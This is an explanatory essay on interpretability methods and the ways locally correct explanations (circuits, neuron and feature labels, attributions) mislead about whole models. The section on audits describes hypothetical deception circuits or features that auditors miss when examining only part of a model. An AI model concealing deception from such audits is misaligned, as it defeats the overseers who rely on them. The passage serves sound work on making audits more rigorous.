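# Locally correct explanations that mislead about how a whole model works

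## What does it mean for an explanation to be right in part and wrong about the whole?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Programmers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Reading those numbers directly gives almost no idea of what they do, so researchers work on small pieces of the problem, such as what makes one neuron active or which words in a prompt drove one prediction.

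Each such finding is a local explanation, a claim about one prediction, one component or one set of inputs. A global account is a claim about how the whole model works, or how it produces a whole behaviour, on all relevant inputs. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, describes a common hope that aggregating local knowledge will approach an understanding of the model. This can fail even when every local claim is true, and the failure is hard to notice because rechecking the claims reveals no errors.

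### The parts of a transformer and the ways to explain them

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well it would fit next. For each position in the text the model holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a shared running state. Every layer reads that state and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives each available position a weight and copies something from the positions with large weights, which researchers describe as "attending" to them. Neurons then transform what has arrived. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number for each position. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after the last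 layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the heads and the neurons in layer $k$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give this additive structure as one reason why transformers lend themselves to analysis in parts. The sum looks tidier than it is, though. Layer 9 computes its contribution from a state that layers 1 to 8 have already altered, so taking out an early term changes the later ones as well.

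A common kind of local explanation is the feature label, a short description of what activates a neuron or a feature. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity, often a direction across many neurons, that researchers take to represent something. Researchers label features as well as neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes an automatic way to produce labels. A language model receives some texts that activate the feature and some that don't, and describes the concept found only in those that do. It then applies this label to new texts of both kinds, and the researchers count how often the label matches the feature's activity.

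An attribution is a score for how much each input or component contributed to an output, as in a heat map over the pixels of a photograph. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour.

To test such claims, researchers interfere with the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one input into the model's run on another, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activity replaced by the saved version. If the scores shift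 from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. This test won't detect a component that registers only that the sentence is in English, because both prompts are in English.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Several later studies test a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. Preferring the right name to the wrong one is easier than ranking it above every other word, however. *Reading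 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model is about 80% accurate on the task, presumably because a third word sometimes scores higher than both names.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to turn the attention of three name movers, near the end of the model, away from both Johns. Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they raise the score of "Mary". Two more heads lower that score, and Wang and colleagues can only speculate about why. Eight backup name movers move the right name to the output when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones.

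The circuit kept 87% of the difference between the two logits when all the heads outside it were ablated. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does under a stated measure and intervention. The score is good, but Wang and colleagues tested the circuit further. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated (later work calls this self-repair). They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. They did when the heads were a random selection or one whole class. But an automatic search for the most damaging selections found some that left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, which is most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

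The account also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the neurons running in all their experiments on the circuit, and a separate check showed that the model cannot do the task at all without the neuron layers after the first.

### Adding two digits

Suppose a network adds two digits, so it has 100 possible inputs, and an analyst sees only inputs whose second digit is 0. The network returns 7 for 7 and 0, and 3 for 3 and 0, so the analyst concludes that it copies the first digit. This conclusion predicts the correct output for the 10 inputs the analyst sees and the wrong output for the other 90.

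Repeating the observation will not help, and an experiment may not either. Suppose the network sums one contribution from each digit. The analyst ablates the second digit's contribution by setting it to zero, and the output doesn't change because that contribution was already zero on these inputs. The analyst now has causal evidence for the claim and can correctly report that the second digit made no difference to any output in the sample.

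### Four routes from true parts to a false whole

The analyst there stretched a claim beyond the inputs that supported it. The same thing happens with more established tools. A straight line can fit a curve very well near one point, but, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) points out about local approximations, the fit does not generally show how the model behaves far away. Heimersheim and Nanda attach the same condition to activation patching: a result holds for the distribution of prompts in the experiment and implies nothing about others. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, so the 87% applies to the model on sentences of those forms. It could well change on others, which is easy to forget once people start to speak of "the IOI circuit".

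An explanation of the whole can also be wrong on the very inputs the analyst tested, if the parts interact. Suppose the adding network has two complete adders, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Removing either one alone leaves the sums correct. Both findings are true, but the natural summary, that neither adder matters, is false. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as an OR gate, and the backup name movers as a real instance of one. In an AND gate, the output needs both components intact. If both are corrupted, repairing either one alone has no effect, so a search that repairs components one by one will miss both.

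Biologists have faced a similar problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but that the bird recovers from the deficits caused by permanent damage to such a region. Sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so its effect doesn't cleanly measure what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Even knowing what every component does wouldn't show how these functions depend on one another, and a mechanism consists largely of those dependencies.

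An explanation can also be true of a substitute for the model but not of the model itself. Raw activations are hard to read, so researchers often train a substitute that is easier to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A replacement model stands in for all or part of the network. An analyst can describe the substitute completely and correctly and still be wrong about the original. For example, a table with 100 entries gives the same answers as the adding network, and "it looks the answer up" is true of the table even if the network calculates the sum. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same output by different internal algorithms, so a substitute may contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

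Finally, several explanations of the whole model may fit the same partial evidence. On the analyst's 10 pairs, "copy the first digit", "give the larger digit" and "subtract the second digit from the first" fit equally well. Testing them on all 100 pairs rules them out (the larger digit, for instance, equals the sum for only 19 pairs). But even a complete list of outputs cannot distinguish a network that counts up from the first digit from one that sums two contributions. Experiments on the network's internals can rule out more explanations. Whether the usual tests leave only one is the question of identifiability, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise for mechanistic interpretability in general in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

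A single mistake can involve more than one of these. The analyst with the 10 pairs stretched a claim and also picked one of several rules that fit. It still helps to tell these problems apart, because they need different fixes. Testing a wider range of inputs immediately shows that the copying theory is wrong. It doesn't help with the lookup table, which is right on every possible input, and it may not reveal the spare adder.

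### Explanations that are false even locally

Partly correct explanations differ from explanations that were wrong from the start. The best-known case of the second kind involves saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods draw over an image. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts a test in which Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a model's weights to fresh starting values and drew the maps again. For many methods, the new maps were nearly identical to the old ones. Many also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, a program that doesn't use the model at all. If a map barely changes when the model loses everything it has learned, the map cannot correctly explain, even in part, how the model used its learning on that image.

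A less obvious error is to conclude that a model uses information because one of its layers contains it. Researchers can often recover some property of the input, such as a grammatical category, from a layer's activity. But Hu and colleagues cite work on networks that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. In such cases the layer does contain the information, but the claim that the model uses it there is false even before anyone generalises to the whole model.

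Leavitt and Morcos name two assumptions that researchers too often leave unchecked: that a method reflects real properties of the model, and that the chosen examples represent the phenomenon. The saliency maps violated the first assumption, while the adding analyst applied a sound method to unrepresentative examples. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these cases. In the abstract of a talk, *Illusions of Explanation in Deep Learning* (2024), the philosopher Raphaël Millière uses "interpretability illusions" to mean explanations that appear to reveal how a network processes information but mislead, which covers both cases.

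### Prediction and audits

People often want an explanation of a model so that they can predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that methods for explaining particular outputs cannot support such predictions, even in combination, because they leave out how the system is organised. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label with the word "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution that highlights the label would be correct, but it would not explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, after which it was easy to predict.

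The example is a good one, but it does not fully support the conclusion, because a discovery about some neurons is also a local explanation. It was useful because it described a part of the mechanism at work in many images, and finding such a part does not require an account of the whole model. The IOI circuit supports the same reading. Because the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating the other name would lead the model to the wrong answer. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

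So an incomplete account predicted a failure on new inputs. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. They do not claim to fully understand what happens there.

Auditing requires more, because an auditor usually wants to say that something is absent. Kästner and Crook point to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which the human overseer of a high-risk system should properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations. They think this requires a generalisable understanding of how the whole system works. Barez and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which auditors claim such an understanding too early. In one, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception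 and reports that there is none. The circuit may be in the other 70%, even if everything the team says about the 30% is true. In the other, a safety team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing, while features with harmless labels contribute to the deception. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to state how much of the model they examined and with which tools, for example by writing that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

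## Do labels on single neurons and features hold across the whole model?

The safety team in the last example went wrong because it trusted labels. A label such as "sailing" is a claim about how a neuron behaves on every input, but the evidence for it usually comes from only a few. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records one neuron's activation at each position, and reads the passages where the activation was highest. The researcher then labels the neuron with whatever those passages have in common.

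A list of the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, out of 160,000, covers only one sentence in 16,000, and later layers also receive the neuron's activation on the rest. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten sentences about sailing and of 1 on 5,000 sentences about other journeys. The label "sailing" fits the top ten, but the activations add up to 100 on the sailing sentences and 5,000 on the others, so the label may be far too narrow. If activations below 2 have no effect on later layers, though, the label is fine. The list isn't enough to tell which is the case, because it shows what activates the neuron but not how later layers use the activation.

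The choice of texts matters too. In a collection of recipes, the strongest passages will be about food whatever the neuron does elsewhere.

### One BERT neuron and three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers for a special token, and they treated each number as a neuron. The sentences came from four collections: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 passages from across Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

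Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests an obvious label that describes it accurately but doesn't fit the other two.

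Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random draws. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. There is no reason to expect training to have given these a meaning, yet both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33. A clear theme in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore poor evidence that the neuron stands for anything.

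An arbitrary direction can seem to have a theme because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four collections also occupy regions so different that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which one a sentence came from. The far end of the same direction therefore holds a different group of similar sentences in each collection. Outliers also play a part. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others made up 48% of all the top places, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion. Part of the illusion comes from the annotators, who varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

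Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common along one direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only in the region where that dataset's sentences lie. A local concept is a cluster with no such direction. For example, sentences about mathematics may sit close together even though mathematics doesn't steadily increase in any direction. People who read the top ten sentences mostly see clusters and mistake them for directions.

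To look for global directions, they divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance this happens 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). In any single collection, between 22.7% and 29.6% of the pairs of neuron and token showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. So global directions exist, but most of the trends found in one collection don't appear in all four. The tokens with the most trends were the quotation mark and words such as "can" and "is", which someone reading ten striking sentences would hardly notice.

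They advised testing every label on several datasets. Their study was limited, since annotators judged only 25 neurons and the researchers examined the layers before the last only informally. Also, its "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, whereas most later studies label the units inside the neuron layers, which may behave differently.

### Features have their own problems

Partly because single neurons looked so unreliable, many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders. These approximate the model's activity $x$ at one position as

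$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction from the dictionary and $f_i$ is the activity of that feature. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers then label the features much as they label neurons.

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the features it contains depend on that size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace an existing feature, while others added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Larger dictionaries were still no closer to a list of basic parts. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2 small, it split a feature for Einstein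 into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Depending on the dictionary, an analyst would report either that the model has a unit for Einstein or that it combines three general ones. Even excellent labels wouldn't show which division the model itself uses, if it uses either.

Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to activate on words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A narrower feature for "short" activated instead and also carried the information about the first letter.

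The training penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. If the dictionary keeps them apart, both features need an activity of 1 on the word "short", so the total activity is 2. If the narrow feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reproduce the same $x$ by itself with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

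The label "starts with S" passes any test that uses only cases where the feature is active. To find where the label fails, someone has to look for words that start with S but don't activate the feature. This matters to an auditor because a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on one common kind of deception that has its own narrow feature.

Some features may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights. An automatic labelling procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a dictionary can find a feature for the word "cat". The label "cat" will then predict that feature's activity well without describing anything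 the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a well-known 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar, small-scale result in a BERT with random weights, where some of the activity on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard statistical correction would remove those correlations, but it would not help where an effect is well above chance and no larger than the same effect in a random network. The paper therefore recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the model. The random directions in the BERT study provided the same kind of comparison.

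### The car in the dog neurons

The usual argument for dictionaries starts from superposition, which would make labels on single neurons unreliable. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, introduced this idea with a circuit from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Much of the essay was optimistic, describing neurons that assemble a car from wheels and windows, or a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But in that circuit, the network seemed to spread its car feature over a set of neurons that detect dogs.

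They interpreted this as the network storing information about the car where it would not interfere, so that later neurons could retrieve it. This can work. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons at 1 each, while a dog activates just one of them, at 1.5. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts 2 will be active for the car (3 − 2 = 1) and inactive for the dog (1.5 − 2 is below zero). The network could then detect cars without having dedicated an earlier neuron to them.

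This needs a later neuron that does the adding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay dated 15 October 2026, Cammarata wrote that nothing in the network reads that combination. He now sees the connections from car to dog neurons as ordinary generalisation and composition. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah published, and he knows of no other example.

The connections observed in 2020 existed, but if Cammarata is right, the theory built on them was wrong. The claim that they stored something was also a claim about later layers, which the evidence didn't cover. People then treated this one example as showing how networks in general pack their concepts, and Cammarata says it convinced much of the field, including him.

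Cammarata reinterprets a second famous example in the same way. One InceptionV1 neuron was active for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the reading most people accepted, that the neuron had acquired two features with nothing underlying in common. Cammarata now contends that it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. His reading calls for some caution, since almost any two things share a property if someone looks for one afterwards. Images that contain the V but no cat or car would make a better test.

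Neither example settles whether superposition exists. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron (active for several unrelated things) is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Cammarata offers a more mundane explanation for why the last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. He blames flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is decent evidence that the problem was avoidable in this network, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more concepts.

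In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neuron layers, where interference between features would cause too much noise. If so, the BERT study and the newer work on neurons could both be right, since the 768 numbers that misled the annotators belong to the residual stream.

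### How many neurons have one job?

In 2023, studies of language models found that most neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

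His new figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such models can have a positive or a negative activation, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix topics grew outward step by step. One of them detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call that neuron polysemantic. But almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so it helps that he could follow neurons during training instead of reconstructing a path afterwards.

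He describes the audits as preliminary and says the shares depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the list of activations one reads. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines. He thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related topics and seldom makes the neuron impossible to interpret. Some neurons appeared to have a second function because the tool used only the text before the current word, when the Titanic neuron, for example, was often detecting that "boat" came next.

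Goodfire, the interpretability start-up where Cammarata works, published a more technical study on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at every step. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. That largely addresses the worry about the 5,000 journeys, at least on average. But an average can hide damage to rare behaviours, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

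Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations into what they call modes, based on which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. These groupings are a better basis for a label than a shared topic because they cover what happens after the neuron as well as before it. Some neurons were still truly polysemantic.

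Finally they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- From the description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's activation token by token where activation was high. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
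- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These are much stronger tests than reading a top-ten list, though the first and third would not have detected the BERT illusion. Someone who knew only the Quora questions could have labelled neuron 221 "the meaning of songs", distinguished the questions that activated it most from random ones, and written new ones that strongly activated it. Both tests show that a description names something that activates the neuron, but not that it names everything that does. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures an effect on the model, but it applies to one neuron at a time, in the range where the neuron is easiest to describe.

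Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reach a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples shows how a label based on inputs can mislead. A neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the name John (the tool is called John the Ripper), but the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John.

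### The dispute over the essay

Many readers were enthusiastic about the essay, and one called it a major moment in scientific history, but several established researchers were less enthusiastic. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

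Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. The center has published tiny networks that still lack a full explanation.

Cammarata had called his essay a working hypothesis from the start. According to Newsroom America, he replied to the critics by agreeing that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results on language models, and the companion study followed three weeks later. The study makes it harder to dismiss his claims as "a hunch", but it doesn't answer Hilton's objection, which concerns how much of a model anyone can explain. Goodfire also has a commercial interest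 in the outcome. OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong raised testable objections. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used, since a description that works on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations, and proposed trying gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The concern is the same as in the BERT study, but these datasets would be more demanding.

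inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. The question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models could manage with a smaller share. But they had so many more neurons that the number needed still went up.

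| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less extreme when all active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and did not prune a shared expert that is always on. inneratom-ai found that, including the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all of them together lowers the share to 12%.

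Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A label for such a neuron can be true of every token the neuron receives and still partly describe how the router sorts tokens. inneratom-ai did not check the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may differ there.

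Neither post tests the 90% itself. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will.

### From labels to an account of the network

Even if Cammarata's figures hold up and someone labels the rest, the adding network from the previous section suggests that this would not amount to understanding the network. The adding network could have 20 neurons, one for each value of each digit, with labels such as "the first digit is 7" and "the second digit is 5". Each label would be right on all 100 inputs. To produce a sum, the output adds 7 for the first of these neurons and 5 for the second. If the sign of every connection from the second-digit neurons to the output were reversed, the network would subtract, but all 20 labels would still be right. Two networks can therefore compute different things even when the same complete set of input-based labels is correct for both.

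Labels for outputs, like those of Shone and Dunlap, would distinguish these two, because one would be labeled "adds 5" and the other "subtracts 5". In a deep network, such labels only partly explain what a neuron does. Most of its effect may pass through other neurons, so the result of "adds John" depends on how those neurons respond.

Size is another obstacle. The largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons for a single token. At ten words per label, describing that one step would take nearly three million words. If 3% of those neurons were as obscure as the last few per cent in Qwen3-32B, more than 8,000 would have no label. Hilton and Cammarata probably cite such different numbers because a network could have readable labels on 97% of its neurons even if nobody can explain more than a small part of what those neurons do together.

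Neurons are more useful for narrower questions, since explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer of them. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone studying how a model recalls that fact can therefore start from neurons with readable labels, but would still need to explain how they connect.

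## Do correct explanations of single predictions add up to a correct account of the model?

A loan applicant whom a model has turned down wants to know which facts, such as income or credit history, led to the decision. Attributions answer this question for one case at a time by giving each input a score. The methods that produce them treat the model as a function $f$ from a list of inputs to an output. (Attribution graphs do something similar with the components inside a language model.) But people often average the scores over many cases, chart the inputs that matter most, and treat the chart as a description of the model.

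### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. It is exact for the case in question but doesn't show what a larger change would do. If a model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000 and rejects everyone else, the gradient for income is zero for an applicant who earns £29,000, although earning £1,001 more would reverse the decision.

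Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, a method that covers a wider area. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes LIME as sampling cases near the one in question, running the model on them, and fitting a linear formula with few terms to the outputs. Inputs with large coefficients count as important, but the coefficients describe a local substitute for the model and can change with the size of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to explain whole models, by showing people a varied set of representative predictions.

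SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the output for this case and the average output. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when the inputs in a set $S$ keep their values from this case and the others take random values from the data. With $d$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg write it in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), is

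$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when input $i$ joins the set. The formula averages this change over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes. The values of all the inputs add up to the gap, so a Shapley value is one input's share of the prediction's difference from the average. It does not predict how the output would change if the input changed.

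### Two models with the same chart

Suppose two models each take two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first model returns the product $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 if the inputs match and −1 if they don't. The second returns the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The effect of each input depends entirely on the other input in the first model, and not at all in the second.

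With two inputs, the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Both models have an average output of 0, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For the product, knowing one input leaves the other random with a mean of 0, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are also 0. The only nonzero term is $v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 x_2$, so $\phi_1 = x_1 x_2 / 2$. For the average, $v(\{1\}) = x_1/2$ and $v(\{2\}) = x_2/2$, so both brackets equal $x_1/2$ and $\phi_1 = x_1/2$. The same steps give $\phi_2 = x_1 x_2/2$ for the product and $x_2/2$ for the average.

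| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Product | Shapley values | Average | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| +1, −1 | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | ½, −½ |
| −1, +1 | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |
| −1, −1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 | −½, −½ |

All sixteen Shapley values are exact, and each has size ½. The usual chart shows the mean absolute Shapley value for each input, so it has two bars of height ½ for either model.

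The signs of the attributions can distinguish the two models, because $\phi_1$ always has the same sign as $x_1$ in the average but only half the time in the product. A plot of the signed values against the inputs would show this, but taking absolute values removes it. For a single case, even the signs may not distinguish the models. When both inputs are +1, the two models have the same output and the same attributions, yet changing $x_1$ to −1 lowers the product by 2 and the average by only 1.

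LIME can also mislead about the product. If it fits a linear formula to the case where both inputs are +1 and the two cases that differ from it in one input, the best formula is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. This is correct for all three cases but gives −3 for the fourth, where the model outputs 1. If LIME weights all four cases equally, the best formula has a coefficient of 0 for both inputs, as if neither mattered.

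A bar of height zero can also mislead, and researchers use these charts to decide which inputs to discard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model whose real cases all lie on a ring. The output varies with both inputs, but the Shapley value of one of them is zero everywhere on the ring. This can happen because SHAP combines values from different cases, so it runs the model on points off the ring, where suitably chosen outputs can cancel that input's effect.

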